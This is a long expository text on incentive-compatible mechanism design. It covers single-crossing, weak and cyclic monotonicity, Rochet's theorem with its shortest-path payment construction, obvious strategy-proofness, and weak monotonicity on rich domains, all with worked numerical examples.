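A decreasing allocation rule violates weak monotonicity, so no payments can make it incentive compatible. Suppose an agent who reports a value of 3 wins with certainty, and an agent who reports 5 wins with probability one half. The payment for reporting 3 can be at most 1.5 higher than the payment for reporting 5, or an agent with value 3 would report 5. But it must be at least 2.5 higher, or an agent with value 5 would report 3.

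This reasoning relies on a premise that is easy to miss when value is simply $v \cdot x$: higher types gain more from every extra unit. Economists call this single-crossing, or the Spence–Mirrlees condition. If $u(\theta, q)$ is the value of quantity $q$ to type $\theta$, it requires that

$$u(\theta', q') - u(\theta', q) \;>\; u(\theta, q') - u(\theta, q) \qquad \text{whenever } \theta' > \theta \text{ and } q' > q.$$

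The single-crossing condition gets its name from a graph with quantity on one axis and payment on the other, where the indifference curves of two different types cross at most once.

Without single-crossing, a rule can give more to higher types and satisfy weak monotonicity, yet have no payments that make it incentive compatible. Suppose a company leases trucks to firms of three sizes, and each firm's size is its private information. Every firm gets at least one truck. A large firm's jobs mostly need three trucks, so it has little use for just two.

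| Firm | Trucks it gets | Value of a second truck | Value of a third truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Large | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Weak monotonicity holds for every pair of firms. The medium firm values the second truck more than the small firm does (5 against 4). The large firm values the third truck more than the medium firm does (4 against 2). It also values the second and third trucks together more than the small firm does (5 against 4).

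But the second truck must cost at least 4, or the small firm would ask for two. The third must cost at least 2, or the medium firm would ask for three. The large firm would then pay at least 6 for two extra trucks worth 5 to it, so it would do better to pretend to be small. Checking the firms two at a time cannot reveal this, because the problem involves all three. The exact condition, cyclic monotonicity, also applies to longer cycles of types.

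Under single-crossing, the large firm would value the second truck at more than the medium firm's 5, so it would be willing to pay for that truck whenever the medium firm was, and the problem could not arise. Single-crossing isn't necessary, though. If the large firm valued the second truck at 2, prices of 4 and 2 for the extra trucks would just work.

### Contracts when single-crossing fails

Araujo, Parra and Vieira (2026), in *Monotone Allocations without Single-Crossing*, study the best contract for a buyer or seller in this situation. In one of their applications, a buyer orders a quantity $q$ from a supplier whose scale $\theta$ is private information. The supplier's cost is

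$$\theta q + \frac{q^2}{2\theta} - \frac{\theta}{10}.$$

The first term is overhead, which is heavier for large suppliers, and the second is congestion, which they handle more easily. An extra unit costs $\theta + q/\theta$, which rises with scale when $q < \theta^2$ and falls with scale when $q > \theta^2$. Under a contract that truthful suppliers will accept, the quantity therefore can't rise with scale where $q < \theta^2$ or fall with scale where $q > \theta^2$.

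An order schedule can rise with scale and stay above $\theta^2$ without being incentive compatible. Suppliers' scales are spread evenly between 1/4 and 1/2. If the buyer could ignore the risk that suppliers imitate distant types, she would order $\theta^2(5+\theta)/5$, which meets both conditions. But if she ordered these quantities, the largest supplier would claim to be the smallest, for the same reason that the large firm asks for one truck.

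Under the best contract, the buyer orders the same quantity, about 0.122, from every supplier with a scale of up to about 0.312, and more from larger ones. The largest supplier is indifferent between its own terms and those for small suppliers. This contract earns the buyer about 0.0642, compared with 0.0613 for a solution that Schottmüller published in 2015. The better contract had appeared in an earlier paper, and Araujo and colleagues prove that no other implementable contract earns the buyer more.

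In other cases, the best contract has a jump, and the truck example shows how a jump can help. If a rule gives a small firm one truck and a large firm two, no payments can make it incentive compatible, because the second truck is worth 4 to the small firm and only 1 to the large one. If the large firm gets three trucks instead, any price between 4 and 5 for the two extra trucks makes the rule incentive compatible.

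Araujo and colleagues find something similar when the quantity can vary continuously. Suppose that all types value extra output equally at one particular quantity, and that the buyer's preferred schedule crosses that quantity. Under some further conditions, any continuous contract is worse for the buyer than some contract that jumps over it. Near that quantity, the types barely differ in how they value extra output, so a small jump brings the quantities closer to what the buyer wants with almost no effect on what she must leave the types so that they report their types truthfully.

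### Insurance

Ordering types can also help when the outcome is more complicated than a quantity. An insurance contract, for example, specifies how much of each possible loss the customer bears. Andraos and Ghossoub (2026), in *Implementability in Insurance Markets with Adverse Selection*, ask when an insurer can find premiums that lead every customer to choose the contract meant for her type. They order the types so that higher types face larger losses and are more averse to risk. Such premiums exist if higher types never bear a larger share of any additional dollar of loss.

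For simple contracts that differ in only one number, Andraos and Ghossoub give a necessary and sufficient condition for incentive-compatible premiums to exist, provided that risk aversion strictly increases with type. If the contracts differ only in their deductible, the deductible must not rise with type. If they differ only in the share of losses covered or in the maximum payout, that number must not fall with type. For contracts with both a deductible and a maximum payout, incentive-compatible premiums exist if the deductible doesn't rise with type and the loss at which the payout reaches its maximum doesn't fall, but Andraos and Ghossoub do not show that both conditions are necessary.

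The premiums work like the payments in an auction. In one example, full cover is worth 50 to the lowest type and 80 to the highest, and the share covered rises steadily with type from 20% to 70%. The extra 50 percentage points of cover are worth 40 to the highest type, but she pays only about 33.9 more than the lowest type, because she pays for each slice of cover what it is worth to the lowest type that receives it.

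### Preferences that are not quasi-linear

The payment formula assumes quasi-linear utility, meaning that the buyer's utility is her value minus her payment. Goswami (2024), in *Optimal Strategy-proof Mechanisms on Single-crossing Domains*, drops this assumption for a buyer who cares about her chance of winning $q$ and her payment $t$. For example, her utility could be $\theta q - t^2$, so that each further dollar hurts more than the last. The formula still works here if it is applied to $t^2$ instead of $t$. With thresholds at 2 and 5, the buyer would pay 1 for the half chance and $\sqrt{3.5}$, or about 1.87, for certainty. This substitution fails if types differ in how much they dislike paying, as when buyers with low values for the good also find it harder to part with money.

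Goswami keeps the single-crossing condition, which here means that the indifference curves of any two types meet at most once, and uses it to order the types. The domain must also be rich, in the sense that if one bundle has a higher chance of winning and a higher payment than another, some type is indifferent between the two.

Every strategy-proof mechanism on such a domain is monotone, so a higher type never has a lower chance of winning and never pays less. The indifference curve a type ends up on must also move continuously as the type changes. If the mechanism offers only finitely many bundles, these two conditions are also sufficient for strategy-proofness. In that case, the second condition means that a type at a threshold is indifferent between the bundles on either side, like the agent with a value of 5 in the auction example. The conditions apply to the rule and the payments together,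 so one can't test the rule first and work out the payments afterwards.

### Auctions on networks

In some online auctions, sellers can reach only their own contacts and rely on them to invite others. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproofness and Monotone Allocation of Auction in Social Networks*, describe a bidder's type by her value and the set of people she can invite. She can invite some or all of these people, but no one else. Strategy-proofness requires that her best strategy is to report her true value and invite everyone in the set, even though each person she invites may outbid her.

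A mechanism that Kawasaki and colleagues proposed in 2020 for selling several identical items fails this test. In an example with three items and six potential bidders, bidder D loses if she invites her contact H, but if she doesn't, she wins an item for 6, less than it is worth to her. Monotonicity in value doesn't rule this out, because it only compares reports with the same invitations.

Some rules are monotone in value but have no truthful payments. Suppose a seller with one item knows only Dana, and Dana knows Hal. The rule gives the item to Dana if she doesn't invite Hal and to Hal if she does, whatever they bid. Raising her bid never makes Dana lose, so the rule is monotone in value. But she will invite Hal only if the seller pays her at least what the item is worth to her, minus any price she would have paid for it. The reward can't depend on her bid, so if her value has no upper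 limit, any fixed reward will sometimes be too small.

Guo and colleagues identify two kinds of value-monotone rule that have truthful payments. In the first kind, inviting more people never makes it easier to win. The payments are calculated from the lowest bid that would win, so a bidder must be able to win with a high enough bid whomever she invites. Dana can't do that under the rule above, because no bid wins her the item once she has invited Hal. She can if the item goes to the highest bidder, which is also a rule of the first kind. Suppose Dana values the item at 6 and Hal at 10. Without Hal, Dana would get the item for nothing, so the seller has to reward her for bringing him. The reward must be 10, because Dana would still lose to Hal if her value were just below 10. Hal pays 6, so the seller loses 4.

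In the second kind of rule, inviting more people never makes it harder to win. For example, the seller could give Dana the item whenever she outbids everyone who could have come without her. Dana then can't lose the item by inviting Hal, so the seller doesn't have to reward her for inviting him. The disadvantage is that Dana keeps an item that Hal values more. Guo and colleagues show that in some networks, every rule of this kind fails to give the item to the person who values it most.

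## Cyclic monotonicity, the exact condition

The truck-leasing rule satisfies weak monotonicity for every pair of firms, yet no payments make it truthful. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example of the same kind with three types and three outcomes. One can think of $a$ as getting nothing, $b$ as one unit of a good and $c$ as two.

| Type | Value of $a$ | Value of $b$ | Value of $c$ | Outcome under the rule |
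|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 55 | 70 | $a$ |
| 2 | 0 | 60 | 85 | $b$ |
| 3 | 0 | 40 | 75 | $c$ |

Going from $a$ to $b$ is worth 60 to type 2 and 55 to type 1. Going from $b$ to $c$ is worth 35 to type 3 and 25 to type 2. Going from $a$ to $c$ is worth 75 to type 3 and 70 to type 1. In every pair, the type that gets the larger quantity values the difference more, so the rule is weakly monotone.

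No prices make all three types report truthfully, even though some price difference works for each pair of types. Outcome $b$ must cost at least 55 more than $a$, or type 1 would claim to be type 2. Outcome $c$ must cost at least 25 more than $b$, or type 2 would claim to be type 3. So $c$ must cost at least 80 more than $a$. But type 3 will pay at most 75 more for $c$ than for $a$, so she would claim to be type 1.

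The example doesn't depend on having only three isolated types, since Bikhchandani and colleagues extend it to a connected domain.

### The graph of types

Gui, Müller and Vohra (2005), in *Dominant Strategy Mechanisms with Multidimensional Types*, treat the search for payments as a problem about distances in a network. Fix the reports of the other agents, draw a node for each type, and draw an edge from every type to every other. The length of the edge from $v$ to $w$ is what type $w$ gains, before payments, by telling the truth instead of reporting $v$:

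$$\ell(v,w) \;=\; w(f(w)) - w(f(v)).$$

A negative length means that type $w$ would rather have the other type's outcome, so the payments have to discourage her from claiming it. These are the lengths in the example:

| True type | Gain over reporting type 1 | Gain over reporting type 2 | Gain over reporting type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | −55 | −70 |
| 2 | 60 | – | −25 |
| 3 | 75 | 35 | – |

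Type $w$ tells the truth rather than report $v$ if $w(f(w)) - p(w) \ge w(f(v)) - p(v)$, which rearranges to

$$p(w) - p(v) \;\le\; \ell(v,w).$$

The length of an edge is therefore the most by which the payment can rise along it.

On the cycle from type 1 to type 3 to type 2 and back to type 1, the payment can rise by at most 75 on the first edge, then must fall by at least 25 on the second and at least 55 on the third. Type 1's payment would have to be at least 5 lower than itself, which is impossible. The cycle has length 75 − 25 − 55 = −5. In the truck example, the corresponding cycle has length 5 − 2 − 4 = −1.

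Weak monotonicity rules out negative cycles with two edges, because its inequality can be rearranged as $\ell(v,w) + \ell(w,v) \ge 0$. In the example, the three such cycles have lengths 5, 5 and 10.

### Rochet's theorem

A rule is cyclically monotone if no finite cycle has negative length. Written out, this means that for every finite list of types $v^1, \dots, v^k$, with $v^{k+1} = v^1$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Bigl[ v^{i+1}\bigl(f(v^{i+1})\bigr) - v^{i+1}\bigl(f(v^i)\bigr) \Bigr] \;\ge\; 0.$$

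Jean-Charles Rochet proved in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987) that a rule is implementable if and only if it is cyclically monotone. The theorem assumes quasi-linear utility but holds on finite and infinite domains of any shape.

Cyclic monotonicity is necessary for truthful payments to exist. If such payments exist, then $p(v^{i+1}) - p(v^i) \le \ell(v^i, v^{i+1})$ for every edge of a cycle. Adding these inequalities gives zero on the left, since each payment appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The right side is the length of the cycle, which therefore can't be negative.

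For the other direction, suppose that no cycle is negative. We have to construct the payments. Pick any type $v^0$, and let $p(w)$ be the length of the shortest path from $v^0$ to $w$. (With infinitely many types there may be no shortest path, and $p(w)$ is then the greatest lower bound on the lengths of all paths.)

This number is finite. Any path from $v^0$ to $w$ becomes a cycle if we add the edge from $w$ back to $v^0$, and the cycle's length is at least zero. Every path to $w$ therefore has length at least $-\ell(w, v^0)$.

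The payments also make truth-telling optimal. One way to get to $w$ is to take a shortest path to $v$ and then the edge from $v$ to $w$. The shortest path to $w$ can't be longer than that, so

$$p(w) \;\le\; p(v) + \ell(v,w),$$

which is the truth-telling condition for type $w$.

To illustrate the construction, suppose that type 3 valued $c$ at 83 instead of 75. The cycle whose length was negative would then have length 83 − 25 − 55 = 3. Let type 1 pay nothing. The shortest path to type 3 is the direct edge, so type 3 pays 83. The direct edge to type 2 has length 60, but the path through type 3 has length 83 − 25 = 58, so type 2 pays 58. Her payoff is 2, the same as if she claimed to be type 3 and paid 83 for $c$, which she values at 85.

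These are the highest truthful payments when type 1 pays nothing, because the payment can't rise along any path by more than that path's length. The lowest are 55 for type 2 and 80 for type 3. The slack of 3 is the length of the cycle. In Myerson's setting, where types fill an interval, there is no slack. Rochet (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, credits Heydenreich and colleagues with using the graph to work out when there is no slack in general.

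### Swapping outcomes

We can treat the three types in the original example as three people, each holding the outcome that the rule gave her. Their total value is 0 + 60 + 75 = 135. If any two of them swapped outcomes, the total would fall to 130 or 125. But if type 1 took $b$, type 2 took $c$ and type 3 took $a$, the total would rise to 55 + 85 + 0 = 140.

The gain of 5 is the length of the negative cycle with its sign reversed. In general, a rule is cyclically monotone if no finite group of types could raise its total value by trading their assigned outcomes among themselves. In *Optimal Transport in Economics*, Fahli and Galichon (2026) use the same inequality to test whether an observed matching, such as one between workers and firms, maximizes output.

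Prices give another way to see why truthful payments require cyclic monotonicity. Suppose the possible types of one agent are a group of separate people, each outcome has a price, and each person holds her favourite outcome at those prices. Then no exchange within the group can raise the sum of values minus prices. An exchange leaves the sum of prices unchanged, so it can't raise the sum of values either. This result only covers exchanges between types of the same agent, so a cyclically monotone rule can still be very wasteful for the agents who actually take part.

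### The graph of outcomes

If two types get the same outcome, the edges between them have length zero in both directions. Gui and colleagues therefore find it more convenient to use a graph with one node for each outcome. The edge from $a$ to $b$ has length

$$\ell(a,b) \;=\; \inf_{w \,:\, f(w) = b} \bigl[ w(b) - w(a) \bigr],$$

the smallest advantage of $b$ over $a$ among the types that get $b$. The mechanism can't charge more than this extra amount for $b$, or one of those types would switch to $a$.

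A rule is implementable exactly when the graph of outcomes has no negative cycle, because that graph has a negative cycle exactly when the graph of types does. Given a negative cycle of outcomes, choosing for each outcome a type whose advantage is at or very near the minimum gives a negative cycle of types. Conversely, an edge between two types is never shorter than the edge between their outcomes, so a negative cycle of types gives a negative cycle of outcomes.

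This helps when a domain has infinitely many types but only a few outcomes. With three outcomes, there are five cycles to check, three with two edges and two with three edges. In the example, each outcome belongs to a single type, so the two graphs are the same.

### Slopes of a convex function

Rochet's theorem extends an older result in pure mathematics. Suppose that a type is a list $\theta$ of values per unit for several goods, and that the rule gives an agent who reports $\theta$ the quantities $y(\theta)$, which are worth $\theta \cdot y(\theta)$ to her. Under truthful payments, her utility is the most she can get from any report:

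$$U(\theta) \;=\; \max_{\theta'} \bigl[ \theta \cdot y(\theta') - p(\theta') \bigr].$$

For each fixed report, the expression in brackets is a linear function of her true values, with slopes equal to the quantities she receives. The maximum of linear functions is convex, so $U$ is convex, and $y(\theta)$ gives its slopes at $\theta$. At a kink, where $U$ has no single slope, $y(\theta)$ is a subgradient, the slope of a plane that touches the graph there and never rises above it.

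Myerson's result is that, with one good, a quantity schedule is the slope of a convex function exactly when it never falls. That function is the area under the schedule. With several goods, a weakly monotone rule may not give the slopes of any function. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar proved in 1966 that a rule selects subgradients of a convex function exactly when it is cyclically monotone. Rochet recalls that Rockafellar was visiting Paris while Rochet was working on his own paper, and encouraged him to extend the result to arbitrary utility functions.

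The rule fixes the slope of $U$ at every point, so adding up the slopes along a path gives the change in $U$. Around a closed path, that change must be zero. Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues use this fact in *Monotonicity and Implementability* to show that some weakly monotone rules have no truthful payments. They look for a closed path around which the rule's slopes do not add up to zero.

Cyclic monotonicity requires smooth rules to be symmetric. If the agent gets some number of extra pears when her value for apples rises slightly, she must get the same number of extra apples when her value for pears rises by the same amount. A rule that gives her more pears in the first case and fewer apples in the second can still be weakly monotone, but no payments make it truthful.

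### Why the condition is hard to use

As Ashlagi and colleagues point out, weak monotonicity is a condition on pairs of types, while cyclic monotonicity covers every finite sequence of them. The number of cycles grows very quickly with the number of outcomes. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs but more than 1.1 million cycles.

With finitely many types and known edge lengths, a standard shortest-path algorithm quickly finds a negative cycle if there is one, without checking every cycle separately. Proving that a rule works on a whole domain, or that no rule can achieve some goal, is harder. The scheduling bounds came from changing one machine's report and seeing which tasks could move, but a negative cycle may involve many types, none of which has an obvious reason to appear in the argument. Direct proofs do exist, and Ashlagi and colleagues cite one by Lavi and Swamy for a scheduling mechanism.

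Designing the most profitable mechanism is also harder. In Myerson's auction, each type's utility builds up through the types below her, in order, so the seller can calculate in advance the cost of serving a given type more generously. In the repaired example, type 2's utility came from being able to imitate type 3. Rochet shows that in general the paths that determine the utilities form a tree, which depends on the rule. The seller needs to know the tree to calculate the cost of changing the rule, but the change may alter the tree.

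These difficulties are the reason to look for domains, such as convex ones, where pairs are enough.

### Other kinds of incentive compatibility

The proof of Rochet's theorem uses only the fact that each inequality bounds the difference between two payments. Other definitions of incentive compatibility also lead to inequalities of this form, so they have their own cycle conditions.

In some auctions, a bidder's value depends on what the others know, as when several oil companies have surveyed the same field. Strategy-proofness is then usually too strong a requirement, because a rival's lie can mislead an honest bidder about her own value. A common substitute is ex-post incentive compatibility, which requires truthful reporting to be best for each agent at every profile of types, as long as the others are truthful. *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (2019) proves that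 payments can make a rule ex-post incentive compatible exactly when each agent's graph has no negative cycle, and shortest-path lengths again serve as the payments.

Non-obvious manipulability, a weaker requirement than strategy-proofness, also has a cycle condition. It allows a profitable lie unless the lie's best case is better than the truth's best case, or its worst case is better than the truth's worst case. *Non-Obvious Manipulability for Single-Parameter Agents and Bilateral Trade* (2022) uses separate graphs for the best and worst cases, and neither may have a negative cycle.

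### Obvious strategy-proofness

In laboratory experiments, people often bid something other than their true value in sealed-bid second-price auctions, although they can't gain by it. They do so less often when the auctioneer raises the price in the open and bidders drop out one by one. In 2017, Shengwu Li proposed an explanation based on whether a mechanism is obviously strategy-proof, meaning that whenever an agent has to act, the worst she can get by being truthful is at least as good as the best she can get by deviating.

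Suppose a bidder values an item at 10. In a sealed-bid auction, an honest bid of 10 might lose and leave her with nothing, while a bid of 12 might win the item for free. To see that 12 is no better, she has to compare the two bids separately for each combination of bids the others might make. In an open auction where the price has reached 6, leaving gives her 0, and staying until the price reaches 10 can't give her less.

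Ferraioli, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *On the approximation guarantee of obviously strategyproof mechanisms*, found the corresponding cycle condition for finite domains. Because the best and worst cases may involve different behaviour by the others, each node now stands for a profile of everyone's types. An edge joins two profiles if the mechanism asks the agent a question that separates her types in the two profiles while both are still consistent with all the answers so far. Some payments make the mechanism obviously strategy-proof exactly when no agent's graph has a negative cycle. The order of the questions determines which edges exist, so whether a rule meets the condition can depend on that order.

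For ordinary strategy-proofness, checking pairs is always enough when a single number multiplies the quantity an agent receives. For obvious strategy-proofness, Ferraioli and colleagues prove that checking cycles of two edges is enough if each agent's number has at most three possible values. With four values, a longer cycle can violate the condition even when every two-edge cycle satisfies it.

Their counterexample is a procedure for hiring the cheapest of three contractors. Suppose Eve's cost is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and each of her two rivals has a cost of 1, 3 or 4. The buyer first asks Eve whether her cost is 4, then asks the rivals, and continues with lower costs until someone says yes and is dismissed. The buyer then asks the remaining two whether their cost is 1, then 2, and so on, starting with Eve if she is still there, and hires the first to say yes. Because a yes always loses the job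 in the first phase and always wins it in the second, every two-edge cycle has non-negative length.

But no payments work. Suppose Eve gets nothing if the buyer dismisses her at the first question.

- If her cost is 3 and both rivals have a cost of 4, she gets the job. The buyer must pay her at least 3, or she would rather have been dismissed.
- If her cost is 1 and both rivals have a cost of 4, she must also get at least 3, since she could have won the job by claiming a cost of 3.
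- If her cost is 2 and a rival's is 1, she loses. Had she claimed a cost of 1, she might have received 3 for a job that costs her 2, so the buyer must pay her at least 1 for losing.
- If her cost is 4, she should admit it and get nothing. But by denying it she might have lost later and received 1.

These four profiles form a cycle of length −1. The argument relies on comparing cases in which the rivals have different costs, and ordinary strategy-proofness involves no such comparisons. Paying the winner the second-lowest cost makes the same hiring rule strategy-proof. The buyer can even make the rule obviously strategy-proof by lowering the offered price until only one contractor is still willing to work.

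Ferraioli and Ventre (2023), in *On the Connection between Greedy Algorithms and Imperfect Rationality*, show that the failure always has this pattern. If no two-edge cycle is negative, any negative cycle contains four profiles in which the agent has four different costs and gets more work at the second-highest cost than at the second-lowest, just as Eve gets the job at a cost of 3 but loses it at a cost of 2.

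They use this to find out how much obvious strategy-proofness costs in scheduling when each owner's only secret is the speed of her machine, a setting where ordinary strategy-proofness costs nothing. For obviously strategy-proof mechanisms with $n$ machines, the worst-case ratio depends on how many speeds each machine might have:

| Possible speeds per machine | Best ratio to the shortest makespan |
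|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | About $\sqrt{n}$ |
| 4 | At least $n/2 + 1$ |
| 5 or more | $n$ |

Two-edge cycles are enough to prove the bound for three speeds. The bound for five or more speeds needs four-edge cycles, since any mechanism with a ratio below $n$ creates a negative four-edge cycle.

Obvious strategy-proofness assumes that an agent can plan all her future moves. Ferraioli and Ventre (2024), in *An Algorithmic Theory of Simplicity in Mechanism Design*, consider agents who plan only their next $k$ moves after the current one and fear the worst about what they will do later. Even an open auction can fail this stricter condition. Suppose the possible values are 1 to 5 and a bidder with a value of 4 plans only two moves, at prices of 2 and 3. She can't rule out that she will later stay in at 5 and lose 1, while she would lose nothing by leaving at once. This version also has its own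 cycle condition, which Ferraioli and Ventre use to work out which rules remain possible when each agent either wins or loses. The mechanism can ask each agent at most $k+2$ questions, and by the last one, her answer must settle her result for all but at most one of her types.

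## Why weak monotonicity is enough on rich domains

In the three-type example, a weakly monotone rule had no truthful prices, but the domain was very small. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 2006 that on a rich domain, which contains every type consistent with a few basic facts about preferences, a rule is implementable if and only if it is weakly monotone. The theorem covers rules with finitely many outcomes and no lotteries. For such rules, a designer can check only pairs of types and ignore longer cycles.

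Two groups had independently found versions of this result. *Towards a characterization of truthful combinatorial auctions* (Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan, 2003) showed that weak monotonicity is sufficient in auctions where bidders report a value for every bundle of goods and those values have no upper limit. *Incentive Compatibility in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Bikhchandani, Chatterji and Sen, 2003) proved sufficiency for identical units whose values do have an upper limit. The six authors then combined parts of both papers.

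### Ordered outcomes and rich domains

Some preferences are the same for every type. For example, if bidders can throw away goods they don't want (free disposal), every bidder values a bundle at least as highly as any smaller bundle it contains. Bikhchandani and colleagues represent these shared preferences as an order on outcomes, where $a \succeq b$ means that every type values $a$ at least as highly as $b$. A domain is rich if it contains every assignment of non-negative values to outcomes that respects this order.

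The order restricts values more in some settings than in others. When a town chooses among projects, nobody knows in advance which one a resident prefers, so the order is empty and the rich domain contains all non-negative values. In an auction of an apple and a pear, the two together rank above either one, but neither fruit ranks above the other. In an auction of identical units, the order is complete, because more units are always at least as good as fewer.

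Richness is a strong requirement. A rich domain must allow arbitrarily high values, and only the order may restrict how values relate to one another. For example, if every bidder values the apple and the pear together at exactly the sum of their separate values, the domain is not rich, because it leaves out bidders who want the pear only if they also get the apple.

### Recovering prices from the rule

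To prove the theorem, we have to find truthful prices for a rule about which we know only that it is weakly monotone. The prices therefore have to come from the rule itself. As before, fix the reports of the other agents. For two outcomes $a$ and $b$, let

$$\delta(a,b) \;=\; \inf_{v \,:\, f(v) = a} \bigl[ v(a) - v(b) \bigr],$$

the smallest advantage of $a$ over $b$ among the types that get $a$. This is the length of the edge from $b$ to $a$ in the graph of outcomes.

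Suppose a town is choosing among a library, a pool and a park, and Ben faces prices of 0, 3 and 5 for them. His values can be any non-negative numbers, and the rule picks the project with the highest value minus price. Someone who knew which project the rule picks for each type, but not the prices, could work out the prices. The rule picks the park only if Ben values it at least 5 more than the library and at least 2 more than the pool, and some types for which it picks the park are at these limits or arbitrarily close to them. So $\delta(\text{park}, \text{library}) = 5$ and $\delta(\text{park}, \text{pool}) = 2$.

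Now set the price of the park to 0 and make each other project cheaper by its $\delta$. This gives −5 for the library, −2 for the pool and 0 for the park. Adding 5 to each returns the original prices, and adding a constant doesn't affect Ben's incentives. Starting from another project gives the same price differences:

| Project whose price is set to 0 | Library | Pool | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | −5 | −2 | 0 |
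| Pool | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| Library | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Bikhchandani and colleagues use the same recipe for any weakly monotone rule. They pick an outcome $z$ that no other outcome ranks above and set

$$p_a \;=\; -\delta(z,a) \quad \text{for every outcome } a,$$

which makes $p_z$ equal to 0. In an auction, $z$ can be the bundle of all the objects, if the rule ever assigns it to this bidder. In the town example, any of the three projects will do.

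### The proof

The first step is to show that the prices work whenever one of the two outcomes being compared is $z$. There are two facts to prove:

1. If a type would do better with $z$ than with $a$ at these prices, the rule doesn't give her $a$.
2. If she would do better with $a$ than with $z$, the rule doesn't give her $z$.

Fact 2 follows from the definition of the prices. If $v(a) - p_a > v(z) - p_z$, then $v(z) - v(a)$ is less than $\delta(z,a)$. Every type that gets $z$ values $z$ at least $\delta(z,a)$ more than $a$, so $v$ does not get $z$.

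Fact 1 requires weak monotonicity, which means that the advantage of $a$ over $z$, $v(a) - v(z)$, is at least as large for any type that gets $a$ as for any type that gets $z$. Equivalently, $\delta(a,z) \ge -\delta(z,a)$. If $v(z) - p_z > v(a) - p_a$, then $v(a) - v(z) < -\delta(z,a) \le \delta(a,z)$, so $v$ cannot be a type that gets $a$.

We still have to compare two outcomes when neither is $z$. Suppose the prices fail, so that some type gets $a$ but would do better with $b$. By fact 2, $a$ can't be $z$. By fact 1, $z$ is no better for her than $a$, so $b$ can't be $z$ either. At these prices, she therefore likes $b$ best of the three.

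The trick is to change two of her values. Raise her value for $z$ until $z$ lies strictly between $a$ and $b$, and raise her value for $a$ by a smaller amount, so that it stays below $z$. For example, suppose that some weakly monotone rule leads to the prices 0, 3 and 5, with the park as $z$, but picks the library for a type that would do better with the pool:

| Project | Price | Original value | Original value less price | New value | New value less price |
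|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library ($a$) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pool ($b$) | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Park ($z$) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 2 |

With the new values, the rule can't pick the library, because the park is now better (fact 1). It can't pick the park, because the pool is better still (fact 2). So it must pick the pool. But the pool's advantage over the library has fallen from 5 to 4.5, so weak monotonicity doesn't allow the outcome to change from the library to the pool.

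If there were a fourth project, the rule might pick that one instead. Its value hasn't changed either, so its advantage over the library has also fallen by 0.5, and the contradiction is the same. The argument needs the small increase in the library's value because without it these advantages would have stayed the same, and weak monotonicity would then allow the outcome to change.

#### Where the proof uses richness

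Weak monotonicity only restricts the rule at types in the domain, so the type with the new values must be in the domain. If the order is empty, a rich domain contains all non-negative values, so there is nothing to check. If the order is not empty, raising some values but not others might violate the order. Raising the value of $z$ is safe because no other outcome has to be worth at least as much as $z$, which is why $z$ was chosen to be undominated at the start.

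Raising only the value of $a$ can make it worth more than a bundle that contains it. This happens, for example, if $a$ is the apple and the bidder values the apple and the pear together no more than the apple alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore also raise, by the same small amount, the value of every outcome other than $z$ that ranks above $a$ and had the same value as $a$.

If $c$ ranks above $a$, then $z$'s advantage over $c$ is never larger than its advantage over $a$, so $\delta(z,c) \le \delta(z,a)$ and $c$ costs at least as much as $a$. Since $c$ and $a$ have the same value, $c$ is no better than $a$ at these prices. It is therefore worse than $z$, and fact 1 excludes it.

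The proof also relies on values having no upper limit. The increase in $a$ can be tiny, but the increase in $z$ has to close the gap between $z$ and $a$, which may be large. If values have a limit, the new type may not be in the domain.

#### Several agents

With several agents, the argument applies to each one separately, and the order can differ from agent to agent. In an auction where bidders care only about what they receive, all allocations that give a bidder the same bundle count as one outcome for her.

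The designer could also start from prices and let every agent choose a favourite outcome. With a single buyer, any list of prices leads to a truthful mechanism. With several buyers, each buyer's prices generally depend on the others' reports, and the designer must ensure that, for every profile of reports, the buyers don't choose more units in total than are available. If she instead starts from a rule that always assigns the available units, she only has to check that it is weakly monotone.

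### Identical units with bounded values

If the objects for sale are identical, values can have an upper limit. An outcome is then the number of units a buyer gets, from 0 to $K$. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a buyer's type by her marginal values $v_1, \dots, v_K$, where $v_k$ is what the $k$th unit adds to the value of the units before it. Getting nothing is worth 0. Weak monotonicity requires that if changing her report gets her more units, her reported value for the extra units has not fallen.

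Let $\bar a_k$ be the highest possible value of the $k$th unit. The theorem holds for two kinds of domain:

- Each $v_k$ can be anything from 0 to $\bar a_k$, whatever the other marginal values are.
- Each $v_k$ is between 0 and $\bar a_k$, and the ratio $v_k / \bar a_k$ never rises from one unit to the next. If the limits are all equal, this means that each unit is worth no more than the one before.

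With small changes, the proof also covers units that become more valuable as the buyer gets more of them, as can happen with radio spectrum licences.

The price $c_k$ of the $k$th unit is the lowest value that any type getting exactly $k$ units places on it, and $k$ units cost $c_1 + \dots + c_k$. For these prices to work, $c_k$ must also be the highest value that any type getting only $k-1$ units places on the $k$th unit.

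Suppose there are two units, each worth between 0 and 10 to a buyer. Start with a type that values both at 0, raise the value of the first unit to 10, then raise the second to 10. Leaving aside ties at the edge of the domain, the rule gives the buyer no units at the start, one when her values are 10 and 0, and two at the end. As the first value rises, there is therefore a switching point, with types just below it getting nothing and types just above it getting one unit. So the lowest first-unit value among all types that get one unit can't be above the switching point, and the highest among all types that get none can't be below it. Weak monotonicity requires that lowest value to be at least as high as that highest value, so both equal the switching point, which is the price of the first unit. The same reasoning gives the price of the second unit. Both kinds of domain contain all the types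 along this path.

#### The case of two units

Bikhchandani, Chatterji and Sen sketch the rest of the argument geometrically for two units. Suppose the method above gives $c_1 = 6$ and $c_2 = 3$, and that the two values can vary independently. Consider three types close to the point (6, 3):

| Value of first unit | Value of second unit | Units she gets |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 6.1 | 2.9 | 1 |
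| 6.1 | 3.1 | 2 |

The first type can't get one unit, because every type that gets one unit values the first unit at 6 or more. It can't get two, because every type that gets two values the second at 3 or more. The same reasoning gives the other two rows.

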